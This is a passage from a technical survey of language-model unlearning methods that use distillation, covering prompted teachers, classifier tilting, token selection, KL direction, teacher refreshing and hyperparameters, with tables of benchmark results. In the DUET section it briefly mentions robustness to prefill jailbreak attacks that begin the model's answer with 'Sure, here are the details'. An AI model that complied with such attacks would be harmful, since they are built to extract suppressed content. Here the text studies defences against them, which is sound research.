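| Instruction to the teacher | Overlap on forget questions (lower is better) | Overlap on unrelated questions (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, about Harry Potter | 6.0 | 78.3 |
| Short, about Harry Potter | 10.1 | 82.0 |
| Refuse every question | 25.6 | 50.5 |
| Shorten the answer | 27.6 | 83.5 |

The last row suggests that the overlap can fall without any forgetting. An instruction to be brief, with no mention of Harry Potter, lowered it by 12 points, probably because the answers changed in style. A refusal also lowers the overlap, whether or not the model still knows the answer.

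The test of K raises the same doubt. The forget score was 6.1 with K = 1,000, the value Zhong and colleagues chose, and 9.6 with K = 5,000. With K = 1, it was 5.7, although the loss then covered only the teacher's most likely token and put no direct pressure on the logit of any correct answer. Learning to begin a refusal was apparently enough to lower the score. K = 1 mainly affected unrelated questions, where overlap dropped to 63.2.

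Averaging teachers did not help here. Three differently worded instructions gave a forget score of 9.8, against 4.9 for a single instruction in the same comparison. Averaging over names works because each name leads to a different false answer and the errors cancel, whereas averaging three refusals in different styles only blurs the response the student is supposed to learn.

*Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (Zhong, Liu and Zhu, 2026) adds a second sum to the loss, weighted by α, over the K tokens that the student ranks highest. If "Ron" is near the top for the student but missing from the teacher's list, the first sum leaves it out. The second sum includes it and pulls its logit down to the teacher's value.

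They also gave the teacher a separate instruction for each of three goals: forgetting the topic, answering questions on neighbouring topics, and resisting prompts that begin the model's answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here are the details". They rewrote all the training data as questions and answers and used another language model to generate the attacks. The table separates the effect of the new loss from that of the other changes.

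| Method | Forget overlap | General overlap | Neighbouring topics | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET, all instructions combined | 3.2 | 71.3 | 26.8 | 39.5 |
| New data and instructions, DUET's loss | 3.2 | 74.0 | 57.6 | 12.5 |
| New data and instructions, two-sided loss | 2.7 | 78.1 | 58.5 | 12.5 |

Most of the improvement on neighbouring topics, and all of it on attacks, came with the new data and instructions. The second sum mainly helped general knowledge. The comparison tests the loss at only one value of α, so it doesn't show how to set the weight.

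Prompted teachers produce refusals, whereas a retrained model would often give a fluent false answer. They suit a developer who wants visible refusals on a topic that fits into one instruction, but not one who wants to remove particular documents, which is why the second group restrict their method to concepts.

### Tilting the distribution with a classifier

A classifier can replace the second language model. In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) treat the original model's distribution as a mixture of two distributions, one for retained text and one for forgotten text. By Bayes' rule, they can recover the retained distribution exactly by multiplying each token's probability by the probability that the resulting text belongs to the retained part. The classifier estimates this second probability.

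The estimate doesn't have to be far off to cause trouble. Suppose the classifier gives both names in the running example a 0.05 chance of belonging to retained text, and "a" and "the" a chance of 0.95. "Ron" starts so high that it still ends at 0.66. Block and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. A classifier with a small average error can leave an error on the forget text that grows with the height of that text's probability peaks. They therefore flatten the original distribution first:

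p(y | x)^(1/T) · f(x, y), rescaled to add up to one

The temperature T is the control, and T = 1 means no flattening.

| Next token | Original | Classifier, T = 1 | Classifier, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Hermione | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| a | 0.015 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| the | 0.005 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

Flattening also affects retained text. If an ordinary word has a probability of 0.95 and the only alternative has 0.05, T = 2 lowers the word's probability to 0.81 even when the classifier treats both words alike. Block and colleagues prove that this side effect is worse for more predictable retained text, so T should be no higher than forgetting requires.

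The method needs labeled forget and retain texts. Its classifier is a small linear layer on the frozen model's internal states. The practitioner can compute these states once and store them, so training takes little compute. On TOFU, the method improved both forget quality and utility over the baselines. The method corrects the output at run time, but the corrected distribution could also serve as a target for distillation, as in Divergence Decoding.

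### Keeping a model that has memorised the text

Several of these methods create a model that has learned the forbidden text at least as well as the original. The table shows what each method requires and what remains in use afterwards.

| Method | Forbidden material needed | Extra model for the target | In use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Who's Harry Potter* | Full text | Reinforced model | Student only |
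| RKLD | Full text | Reinforced model | Student only |
| Averaged names | Documents about the person | None | Student only |
| Divergence Decoding | Full text | Two small models | Original and both small models, unless distilled |
| DUET and its successor | Questions | None | Student only |
| Temper-Then-Tilt | Labelled text | Classifier | Original and classifier |

An auxiliary model is useful because it can find related tokens that no one has listed. The reinforced model can identify "Hermione" without a dictionary, and ordinary fine-tuning is enough to produce it. A developer who uses the auxiliary model only to build a target can delete it when training ends. However, keeping Divergence Decoding's small models in use can preserve more utility. At α = 1.5, the corrected model lost no measurable utility, while the distilled one lost about 5%.

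However, a model trained to recall the text contains a copy of what the developer was supposed to remove. It has to be stored securely, and a person who has requested erasure could reasonably object to further training on their data. Correction at run time has a more basic weakness, because the original model remains in service with all its knowledge, and anyone who obtains its weights can run it without the correction. Similarly, Wang and colleagues consider their teacher unsuitable as an unlearned model because it removes nothing from the parameters.

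Run-time correction therefore looks like a stopgap for a legal erasure request until the developer distills the result and deletes the auxiliary models and the original. The objection is weaker for a hosted service that only has to stop reproducing a text, because users never have access to the weights.

Sometimes the developer can avoid using the forbidden text. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write fictitious biographies of the people to be forgotten, then built the averaged targets from these biographies instead of the real pages. The student trained this way forgot nearly as much as the one trained on the real pages, although neither the biographies nor the replacement names contained a true fact about those people.

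## Choosing positions, divergence and teacher

After deciding what the target distribution should look like, a practitioner still has to choose where in the text to apply it, how to measure the model's distance from it, and whether to compute it once or recompute it as the model changes. The text before each position also matters, and it can come from the forget documents or from answers the model has just written. Researchers usually present these choices as separate settings, but some of them conflict.

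### Which positions to edit

UNDIAL and Unilogit lower the probability of the actual next token at every position in the forget text. Many of those tokens are ordinary words that a retrained model would also predict, and Vasilev and colleagues list this equal treatment of tokens as a limitation of Unilogit. The table compares this approach with three more selective rules, using an invented short answer about an author's father and invented probabilities for a model that has memorised the text.

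| Token | Probability | Every token | Nouns and names | Least likely half | Start of sensitive phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her | 0.97 | edit | | edit | |
| father | 0.995 | edit | edit | | |
| was | 0.98 | edit | | edit | |
| an | 0.96 | edit | | edit | |
| opt | 0.90 | edit | edit | edit | edit |
| omet | 0.999 | edit | edit | | |
| rist | 0.9999 | edit | edit | | |
| . | 0.99 | edit | | | |

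FUNDIAL, a variant of UNDIAL, keeps the loss only at tokens that belong to a noun or a named entity, which Dong and colleagues identify by running the spaCy parser over the forget text. On the Extraction Challenge set, FUNDIAL gave a better trade-off curve between extraction likelihood and MAUVE than UNDIAL. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can miss sensitive information. For example, it would miss a secret expressed by a verb. It also edits "father" in the table, although that word reveals nothing sensitive.

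SHRED selects positions by probability and needs no parser. Hu and colleagues run the original model over each forget text, rank the positions by the probability of the actual next token, and edit the fraction P with the lowest probabilities. They exclude the opening tokens (the question, the start of a document, or the overlap with the previous chunk of a long one), which are improbable only because the model has too little context to predict them.

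The ranking works because a model learns different tokens from different amounts of text. It has seen "was" after "father" in many sentences, and "opt" after "an" in perhaps one document. Memorising that document raises both probabilities, but the common continuation usually remains more likely. The useful measure is therefore a token's probability relative to the others in the same text. In the table, even the least likely token has a probability of 0.90, so a cutoff of 0.5 would select nothing.

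Hu and colleagues illustrate this pattern with six examples and do not measure how often it fails. It is likely to fail where several wordings are equally good, such as at the start of a sentence, because the actual word is improbable there but reveals nothing sensitive. Editing a fixed fraction of positions also takes no account of how much of a text is sensitive. With P at 50%, the rule edits "Her" and "was" only to reach that fraction.

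PALU edits only the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase, and someone must mark those phrases beforehand. The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if "opt" falls to 0.01, "optometrist" cannot be more likely than 0.01, however predictable its ending is. Leaving the ending alone is reasonable for an ordinary word like this one, but less so for names. "Weasley" after "Ron" is itself knowledge from the books, so if PALU edited only the first token, anyone who typed "Ron" could still get the surname.

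### How many positions to edit

Hu and colleagues tested P at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% on TOFU, each with several batch sizes and learning rates. The model kept most of its utility but forgot little at 10%, and it forgot the most and lost the most utility at 100%. The trade-off curves between forgetting and utility were best at 50% (the default) and 75%, and strictly worse at 100% than at smaller values.

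SHRED describes the 100% setting as essentially UNDIAL. But that run still uses SHRED's complete removal of the forgotten token instead of UNDIAL's fixed shift, so it does not test UNDIAL directly.

The sweep also changes two things at once, because raising P to 100% edits more ordinary words and leaves no position unedited. Unedited positions act as anchors, since SHRED's loss there grows only if the model drifts from the original. The anchors seem to matter in long runs. With them, utility stayed within 0.02 of its level for tens of thousands of steps after convergence, while at 100% it moved further away.

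FUNDIAL helps separate the two effects. It drops the loss at unselected positions, so it has no anchors, yet it still did better than UNDIAL. Selection therefore appears to help by itself, although the evidence comes from a different test bed and a much smaller model.

### Measuring which tokens depend on the secret

Low probability is an indirect sign of sensitivity. *CUSE* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures sensitivity more directly in models that take images as well as text. It replaces the person's face in the image and the name in the question, then compares the original model's log-probability for each answer token before and after the replacement. If a token's log-probability falls, the token depends on the person's identity. In a preliminary analysis, about 20% of tokens were highly sensitive.

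They keep every position and use the drop to weight the forget loss. Tokens with no drop get a weight of 1, and those with a large drop get up to 3. The weights are then rescaled to average 1 within each answer. For example, if a fifth of an answer's tokens had a weight of 3 and the rest had a weight of 1, the rescaled weights would be 2.14 and 0.71.

This mild reweighting had a large effect in a test with LLaVA-1.5-7B on invented personal profiles. Accuracy on classification questions about the forgotten people was 24.0% with equal weights, 28.0% with random weights and 11.2% with measured weights. Accuracy on retained people was between 58.7% and 60.5% in all three runs. Random weights led to less forgetting than equal ones, so the gain must come from weighting the right tokens. A text-only version could replace just the name, as the name-replacement methods already do to build their targets,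 but this would require one more pass over each text.

### The direction of the divergence

Forward KL, KL(target‖model), pushes each logit in proportion to the gap between the model's probability and the target's. For reverse KL, KL(model‖target), the derivative with respect to logit j is

p_j · [ln(p_j/q_j) − KL(p‖q)]

This becomes simpler if the tokens other than the forgotten one, y, have the same proportions among themselves in the model and in the target. They do at the start of training whenever the edit changes only the logit of y. Every other token then has the same ratio pᵢ/qᵢ = (1 − p_y)/(1 − q_y), and the divergence reduces to two terms:

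KL(p‖q) = p_y ln(p_y/q_y) + (1 − p_y) ln[(1 − p_y)/(1 − q_y)]

Substituting this into the derivative for y and collecting terms gives

p_y(1 − p_y) · {ln[p_y/(1 − p_y)] − ln[q_y/(1 − q_y)]}

The term in braces is the logit gap, which is how far the edit lowered the forgotten token's logit. For UNDIAL's target, this gap is γ at the start of training. The table uses Unilogit's target of 1/32,000.

| Probability of forgotten token | Logit gap | Push, reverse KL | Push, forward KL |
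|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8.2 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 12.6 | 1.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 15.0 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 0.9999 | 19.6 | 0.002 | 1.00 |

Reverse KL pushes a token down harder than forward KL when the token's probability is below about 0.92, and less hard above that. Because AdamW largely cancels the overall size of a loss, differences between rows (probabilities) matter more than differences between columns (KL directions). Reverse KL pushes a token at 0.50 about 1,300 times as hard as one at 0.9999, while forward KL pushes the token at 0.50 half as hard as the one at 0.9999. Under the same condition, both directions distribute the upward push among the other tokens in identical proportions, so the choice of direction affects only how much weight each position receives.

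### Two experiments that disagree

Vasilev and colleagues compared the two directions of KL divergence on MUSE-News. They tuned a forward-KL version of Unilogit to match the utility of the standard version, which uses reverse KL, and found that the standard version forgot clearly more. They attribute this to reverse KL being mode-seeking, meaning that it heavily penalises a model for giving high probability to a token that the target makes unlikely.

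*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* reports the opposite result. Its "anchor" is the frozen teacher, the original model with the question hidden, so "anchor-first" means KL(target‖model), which is forward KL as defined here. In the earlier method that it improves on, "forward KL" means the other direction, so a reader who goes by the name alone could easily reverse the finding.

The experiment trained LLaDA-8B on TOFU's 10% task with the same settings for both directions. The table shows the forgotten token's average probability and the share of positions where that probability was still above 0.99.

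| Epoch | Average, reverse KL | Average, forward KL | Above 0.99, reverse KL | Above 0.99, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.960 | 0.960 | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| 1 | 0.951 | 0.714 | 75.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.442 | 55.8% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.370 | 22.4% | 1.0% |
| 9 | 0.552 | 0.366 | 18.8% | 0.9% |

The slow first epoch under reverse KL matches the formula's prediction for tokens the model is nearly certain of at the start. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* also proves that the reverse-KL gradient vanishes as the model approaches certainty, for any target that gives every token some probability. It rejects the mode-seeking explanation, arguing that forward and reverse KL have the same minimum.

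The two curves levelled off at different heights, which the paper attributes to the non-convex shape of the loss. The learning-rate schedule may have contributed, since the rate fell along a cosine curve and the model could change little in the last epochs. A lower average is not necessarily better. Koh and colleagues found that retrained Llama models gave TOFU's answer words a probability of about 0.4, which suggests that 0.37 may not be far from ideal, although their figure comes from a different kind of model.

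The most obvious explanation for the disagreement is that the models differed in starting confidence. LLaDA had been fine-tuned on TOFU for 1,000 epochs before unlearning, so most of the tokens to be forgotten were in the range where reverse KL has very little gradient. The MUSE-News model has memorized its articles less thoroughly, with a VerbMem score below 60, and probably has many more tokens at middling probabilities. Vasilev and colleagues do not report the starting probabilities, so this explanation is a guess.

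The choice of positions may also matter. Unilogit's target makes every actual next token unlikely, including words such as "was". Forward KL has the strongest effect on these nearly certain words, while reverse KL mostly leaves them alone and so selects positions much as SHRED does. The LLaDA teacher predicts ordinary words on its own, so forward KL does less damage to them.

Neither explanation easily accounts for RKLD, where Wang and colleagues found reverse KL far better on TOFU, a benchmark that models usually memorise well. Their target lowers several tokens by large amounts at once, which breaks the equal-proportions condition and enlarges the logit gap. When the target probability is close to zero, reverse KL pushes harder than forward KL as long as the logit gap times (1 − p_y) exceeds 1. With a gap of 30, this holds until p_y reaches about 0.97.

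The source-code study by Jiang and colleagues adds little here. They found that cross-entropy worked better than KL divergence but didn't say which direction of KL they used. Neither direction explains the result, because for their target forward KL should match cross-entropy and reverse KL would be infinite.

One forward pass over the forget set is enough to make a first choice of divergence. If most of the positions to be edited have probabilities above the crossover, forward KL is safer, preferably with a rule that leaves ordinary words unedited. If most are well below it, reverse KL is reasonable and gives ordinary words some protection even without such a rule.

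### A frozen or a refreshed teacher

UNDIAL, SHRED and the source-code method PROD compute their targets once, from the original model. Unilogit recomputes them at every step from the model being trained. Vasilev and colleagues argue that if unlearning brings the model closer to the retrained one, the current model's outputs are a better starting point for the edit than the original model's.

Their comparison with the retrained model on MUSE-News supports this. Only the refreshed targets matched the retrained model better than the original model's unedited outputs did. Lowering γ brought UNDIAL's targets closer to the accuracy of those unedited outputs but never above it, while Unilogit's targets became more accurate over the epochs. Unilogit's final outputs were also closer to the retrained model's than those of UNDIAL or NPO.

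A calculation from the running example shows how a fixed target can make a model forget and still be inaccurate. A shift of 10 reduces the divergence from the retrained model at "Ron" from 3.3 to 1.5. At "are", whose probability stays at 0.95 after retraining, the same shift raises the divergence from 0 to 6.5, an increase more than three times the reduction at "Ron". The inaccuracy may therefore come largely from editing every position. Targets that leave ordinary words unedited might do much better, but the study did not include any.

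Refreshing does not correct this fault, because Unilogit sets the target probability of the forgotten token, "are", to 1/32,000 at every step. All of the improvement during training must therefore come from how the target divides probability among the other tokens.

In a separate ablation, Vasilev and colleagues took Unilogit's targets from the original model instead of refreshing them during training, again tuning for equal utility. The refreshed version forgot more. This is the clearest evidence for refreshing because only the teacher differed, but it covers one benchmark and one level of utility.

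Jiang and colleagues concluded the opposite. They observed that the output tended to collapse to the most frequent token when the target changed with the model, so they used targets from the initial model throughout. They describe this as practical experience and report no experiment on it.

The derivation above helps explain the risk. A refreshed target always keeps the current model's relative probabilities for the other tokens, so the loss depends only on the forgotten token's probability. Under reverse KL, the gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by p_y and by the logit gap. The gap changes slowly, and the p_y factor is the weighting that *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* proposes for gradient ascent. Unilogit adds a stopping point, where the forgotten token's probability is 1/|V|.

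A refreshed target therefore keeps no record of the other tokens' original probabilities. Suppose training at other positions raises the probability of "the" to 0.50 in a context where the original target gave it 0.05. A frozen target pulls it back toward 0.05, but a refreshed target is built from the new value and does not correct the change. SHRED's anchors would stop working with a refreshed teacher for the same reason. The target at an unedited position would always equal the student's own output, so the loss would stay at zero however far the model had drifted.

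PROD's truncation step makes refreshing the target dangerous. After removing the forgotten token, PROD keeps only the smallest set of remaining tokens that holds 80% of the probability, and rescales them. Jiang and colleagues found that this truncation helped when they applied it once. If it were applied repeatedly to a model that follows its target, it would cut off more of the tail each time until every remaining token had a probability above 0.2, leaving at most four tokens. Unilogit avoids this problem by keeping the full vocabulary.

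Training on data other than the forget set probably matters too. PROD trains on forget data alone. On MUSE-News, Unilogit also had a loss that kept the model close to its original outputs on retain texts, a constraint that a refreshed target does not provide. On RWKU, Unilogit had no such loss and did not collapse within three epochs, but the margin was narrow. The reasoning score fell from 43.2 before unlearning to 41.9 with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and to 28.1 with 5 × 10⁻⁷.

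A frozen teacher is therefore the better default when there is no retain set, when the target truncates the distribution, or when the run will be long. Refreshing the teacher is worth trying alongside a retain loss. Neither study reports a compromise, such as recomputing the targets once per epoch, though this would be easy to test.

Memory and storage needs may also influence the choice between a refreshed and a frozen target. A refreshed target needs no second model, because the student's own forward pass supplies the logits, while a frozen one requires either keeping the original model in memory or storing its targets. For MUSE-News's 0.8 million forget tokens, storing full distributions over a 32,000-token vocabulary at two bytes per entry would take about 51 gigabytes. Storing only the most likely tokens, as SHRED does, greatly reduces the space needed.

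### The text in front of each position

All the methods above that edit the actual next token train on the forget text, so the model makes each prediction from the true preceding words. When it generates an answer, it predicts from its own earlier words instead. An unlearned model may begin an answer with an invented name, which creates a context that never occurred in training, and the real names could still appear later in the sentence.

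On-policy distillation trains on such contexts. Ding and colleagues apply it to forgetting in four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a question about the forgotten person.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same question and answer, along with an instruction not to disclose or confirm the sensitive information.
3. At each position of the answer, the student trains toward the teacher's distribution, using forward KL and the sensitivity weights.
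4. The same procedure runs on retained examples, with an instruction to answer accurately and to avoid unnecessary refusals.

The teacher has to be a prompted or otherwise informed model. UNDIAL lowers the logits of forgotten tokens, which would not work here because the student's answer may not contain any.

The table shows the ablation on the invented profiles with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Version | Accuracy on forgotten people | ROUGE-L on forgotten people | Accuracy on retained people |
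|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.2% | 0.645 | 60.7% |
| Fixed answers | 57.0% | 0.372 | 60.3% |
| Own answers, equal weights | 24.0% | 0.192 | 59.7% |
| Own answers, sensitivity weights | 11.2% | 0.129 | 60.5% |

Training on fixed answers lowered the word overlap considerably but left the accuracy almost unchanged. The model had apparently learned to phrase its replies differently but still picked the right option. Training the model on its own answers lowered both word overlap and accuracy. As with DUET, part of the drop may come from a learned habit of withholding answers, since a model that withholds an answer and one that has lost the knowledge can get the same accuracy score.

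The poor result with fixed answers may also come from the teacher. If the fixed answer contains the secret, the teacher has part of it in context when predicting the rest. After "Her father was an opt", even a model instructed to reveal nothing will probably continue with "omet". The target then contains the word to be forgotten, so training toward it helps preserve the secret.

*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* measured the effect of this kind of leak. LLaDA and a similar model, Dream-7B, train on answers with randomly hidden words. In the original procedure the teacher saw the same partly hidden answer as the student. With the question hidden but "Yun-Hwa" still visible, the teacher could easily guess that the missing name was "Hsiao". The revised procedure hides the entire answer from the teacher and leaves the student's input unchanged. With forward KL, the results on TOFU were:

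| Model | Answer visible to teacher | Probability of forgotten answer | ROUGE-L on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Partly | 0.074 | 0.644 |
| LLaDA-8B | No | 0.008 | 0.802 |
| Dream-7B | Partly | 0.107 | 0.512 |
| Dream-7B | No | 0.001 | 0.855 |

Hiding the answer improved both forgetting and retention. With reverse KL, hiding the answer also strengthened forgetting, but retention on LLaDA fell from 0.467 to 0.409. With the revised method, LLaDA gave an empty reply to 71.8% of the forget questions and Dream to 99.0%, whereas a retrained model would usually invent an answer.

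The same leak can occur in on-policy training. Early on, the student still retains the secret and may generate "Harry's best friends are Ron and". Given these words, a prompted teacher is likely to predict "Hermione", and the loss would reinforce that prediction. Ding and colleagues' published formula has no safeguard against this. Its weights could worsen the leak, because "Hermione" is a sensitive token and would count up to three times as much as an ordinary word.

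The teacher for an ordinary language model needs the earlier answer words to track how far the sentence has progressed, so training cannot hide those words from it. The practical remedy is to mask the loss so that training uses only the positions up to and including the first disclosed token, which the teacher predicts before the secret enters its context. Replacing the names in the teacher's copy of the text, as Eldan and Russinovich did, has a similar effect and keeps the later positions usable.

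On-policy training can also miss secrets, because it corrects only what the student writes, and a secret with a probability of 0.01 appears in about one sample in a hundred. As the student improves, its samples contain fewer leaks to learn from, but each sample still requires a round of generation and a pass through the teacher. Training on the forget text includes the secret every time, and it covers the case where a user pastes the first half of a memorised article. On-policy training therefore suits a model that has to answer questions without disclosing something, while training on the forget text is the more direct way to remove a particular document.

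## Setting strength, learning rate, batch size and duration

The shift size, learning rate, batch size and number of steps determine how far training moves the model, while the target, positions and loss determine the direction.

### Shift size

Dong and colleagues tried three values of γ on the Extraction Challenge set with the smallest GPT-Neo model (125 million parameters). The last column is the average over six question-answering tests.

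| γ | Extraction likelihood | Text quality (MAUVE) | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 | 0.499 |
| 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 | 0.498 |

Raising γ from 3 to 10 had a large effect, but raising it from 10 to 30 had almost none. This follows from the odds formula, which gives a token that starts at 0.90 a target of 0.31 with γ = 3, 0.0004 with γ = 10 and about 10⁻¹² with γ = 30. The last two targets are practically the same, as are the probabilities that the other tokens receive. Targets for γ = 10 and γ = 30 differ noticeably only where the model was almost certain. A token at 0.9999 gets a target of 0.31 with γ = 10 and about 10⁻⁹ with γ = 30, which may account for the small further drop in extraction likelihood.

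The question-answering scores hardly changed, so anyone who recorded only those scores would have missed that text quality fell by more than a third at γ = 10.

Larger models lost less quality. With γ = 10, MAUVE fell from 0.781 to 0.736 for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. That model still ranked the true next token first at 78% of positions, down from 95%. If it had matched its target, it would have ranked that token first only where the original probability was extremely close to 1, so training probably ended well short of the target.

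*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) chose γ = 10 for MUSE and γ = 15 for TOFU, and used no retain loss with UNDIAL because the method seemed barely to need one. The higher value for TOFU is consistent with the formula, since models usually memorise TOFU's answers very firmly. A token with an original probability of 0.999 has a target probability of 0.04 with γ = 10 and 0.0003 with γ = 15.

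Other strength controls don't level off this way. *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested ASU on a Gemma 4 model. ASU is a self-distillation method whose strength depends on a pair of temperatures. As the temperatures rose from 1.25 and 2.25 to 3 and 4, one memory score fell from 0.77 to 0 on the forget set and from 0.80 to 0.17 on the retain set.

### Learning rate

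Vasilev and colleagues ran UNDIAL on MUSE-News for ten epochs at a batch size of 32, with an added loss that kept the model close to its original outputs on retain texts. They tried five combinations of learning rate and shift.

| Learning rate | γ | VerbMem | KnowMem | PrivLeak | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 56.6 | 63.3 | −99.8 | 55.0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2 | 42.4 | 58.3 | −99.8 | 52.6 |
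| 10⁻⁵ | 4 | 41.5 | 59.1 | −99.8 | 53.0 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 8 | 40.8 | 56.0 | −99.8 | 48.6 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 22.6 | 25.9 | −98.1 | 30.8 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 21.2 | 18.7 | −96.9 | 26.5 |
| Retrained model | – | 20.3 | 33.9 | 0.0 | 52.3 |

Quadrupling the shift at the lower learning rate changed KnowMem by about two points. Raising the learning rate tenfold at γ = 4 lowered KnowMem by forty points and halved utility.

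AdamW probably explains much of this difference. For a token with probability 0.90, raising γ from 2 to 8 increases the initial gradient on its logit from 0.35 to 0.90, but AdamW cancels most changes in the overall size of the gradient. Raising the learning rate tenfold, however, makes every step ten times longer. A larger γ still increases the weight of the forget loss relative to the retain loss, which may be why utility fell at γ = 8.

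None of the five runs came close to the retrained model. The lower learning rate left KnowMem more than 20 points above the retrained model's, and the higher rate took it 8 to 15 points below. The table has no run at a rate in between, which would be the obvious next one to try. Linear interpolation between the two γ = 4 runs gives a utility of about 36 at the retrained model's KnowMem, though the actual value could be higher or lower.

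On RWKU, where training used no retain texts, the learning rate had a different effect.

| Learning rate | Forget probes (lower is better) | Neighbouring facts | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | 77.5 | 62.3 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 60.6 | 76.3 | 62.9 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 58.7 | 75.5 | 62.7 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 56.9 | 73.2 | 59.8 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 57.2 | 65.5 | 48.5 |

Raising the learning rate fiftyfold increased forgetting by only 3.4 points, while scores on neighbouring facts fell by 10.8 points and factual recall by 14.4. The target may have limited forgetting. Vasilev and colleagues mention γ = 5 for the run at 5 × 10⁻⁶, and that shift gives a token with probability 0.99 a target of 0.40. Unilogit, whose target is far lower, reduced the forget score to 20.4 at the smallest of these rates, so a low learning rate did not by itself prevent forgetting. Unilogit also uses a different divergence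 and a refreshed teacher, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the target. Still, when forgetting stalls while retained ability keeps falling, a larger shift is a better next step than a higher learning rate.

### Whether UNDIAL is robust or hard to tune

Dong and colleagues describe UNDIAL as highly resilient to hyperparameter choices, while Vasilev and colleagues call it challenging to tune. Both groups worked on MUSE-News with the same two learning rates, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, but their setups differed in other ways. Dong and colleagues used no retain set and trained with LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices.

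The two claims are about different properties. Dong and colleagues showed that training converges at every setting they tried, and none of the five runs by Vasilev and colleagues collapsed to zero utility either. A practitioner can therefore expect an UNDIAL run to converge, but still has to search for a setting that produces a useful model.

The evidence that UNDIAL is harder to tune than Unilogit is weaker. Vasilev and colleagues point to Unilogit's smooth trade-off curve, which comes from six runs at five learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. They ran UNDIAL at only two rates, ten times apart, so its curve could hardly look smooth. Two of the Unilogit runs have the same listed rate, 10⁻⁵, but their scores differ by 5.8 points on VerbMem and 2.7 on utility. This difference, which could come from chance or an unlisted setting, is about as large as the effect of γ at the lower rate.

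*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) searched much more widely, testing twelve learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻³ for UNDIAL and three other methods. For each method, it kept the rate that best balanced forgetting and retention.

### Batch size

Hu and colleagues trained SHRED on TOFU's 10% task with batches of 1, 2, 4, 8, 20 and 40 examples, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Smaller batches kept utility more stable throughout training, even with a single example per batch.

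Hu and colleagues conjecture that noisy updates from small batches let the model find narrow solutions specific to each text. Large batches would average out the noise and push the model toward changes that suit many forget texts at once, which would also affect unrelated knowledge. They cite a similar pattern in research on editing facts in models, but they did not test the mechanism.

A simpler explanation is also possible, because their plot compares runs at equal numbers of steps. After 10,000 steps, a run with batches of 40 has gone through the 400 forget examples 1,000 times, and a run with single examples only 25 times. Gradients averaged over more examples also point in more similar directions from one step to the next, so the steps cancel less and the weights move further from where they started.

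In a second comparison, on MUSE-News, each run had the same training time. Batches of 1 and 2 brought PrivLeak from about −100 to near zero within roughly 10,000 steps, while a batch of 32 barely changed it. The large-batch run probably took far fewer steps, which alone could explain the result. Isolating the effect of batch size would require tuning the learning rate separately for each size and comparing the resulting trade-off curves. Small batches are a reasonable default for SHRED, but it is unclear whether they would help UNDIAL, which Dong and colleagues trained with batches of 64 on GPT-Neo.

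### Duration

Epochs are a poor unit for comparing runs. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) trains on the 10% TOFU task for 10 epochs at an effective batch size of 32, or about 125 steps. SHRED trains on the same task for 50 epochs at a batch size of 2, or about 10,000 steps.

Under AdamW, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps is a rough limit on how far a weight can move. At a constant learning rate of 10⁻⁵, this limit is 0.00125 for the shorter run and 0.1 for the longer one. Copying a learning rate from one setup to the other would therefore change the limit by a factor of 80.

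The stopping time affected how much the model forgot with SHRED on MUSE-News, where PrivLeak rose steadily during training. Hu and colleagues argue that SHRED can be stopped late without a validation check because utility stays nearly flat long after convergence, but flat utility doesn't show that forgetting is also stable.

The training loss is an unreliable guide to when to stop. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked unlearning runs on TOFU's 10% task with Llama 3.2 1B. The training loss changed steadily in one direction, while a combined score for forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse. The experiments cover seven methods, including BS-T but not UNDIAL, Unilogit or SHRED. The losses of these three have known minimums, but reaching the minimum would not show that the model had forgotten the right amount.

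### Cheaper training

Hu and colleagues also tested two ways to save compute, keeping all other settings the same. Storing AdamW's running averages in 8 bits halved GPU memory use and roughly doubled speed, and the trade-off between forgetting and utility stayed the same. LoRA led to about as much forgetting as full training, but utility settled about 8 points lower on a 100-point scale. Hu and colleagues suggest that preserving the original distribution at unedited positions requires changes that LoRA's small added matrices can't express. They did not tune the learning rate for LoRA, so a poorly chosen rate could also explain the lower utility.

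Dong and colleagues found a much smaller difference between LoRA and full training with UNDIAL. On the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo with γ = 10, LoRA gave an extraction likelihood of 0.074 and a MAUVE of 0.723, compared with 0.070 and 0.736 for full training. This fits Hu and colleagues' explanation, since UNDIAL has no unedited positions to preserve, but the models, data and utility measures also differ.

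### How the selection rule changes the result

After a sweep, someone has to pick one run. Yang and colleagues use a deviation score for this:

DS = 100 · √(forget² + (1 − retain)²)

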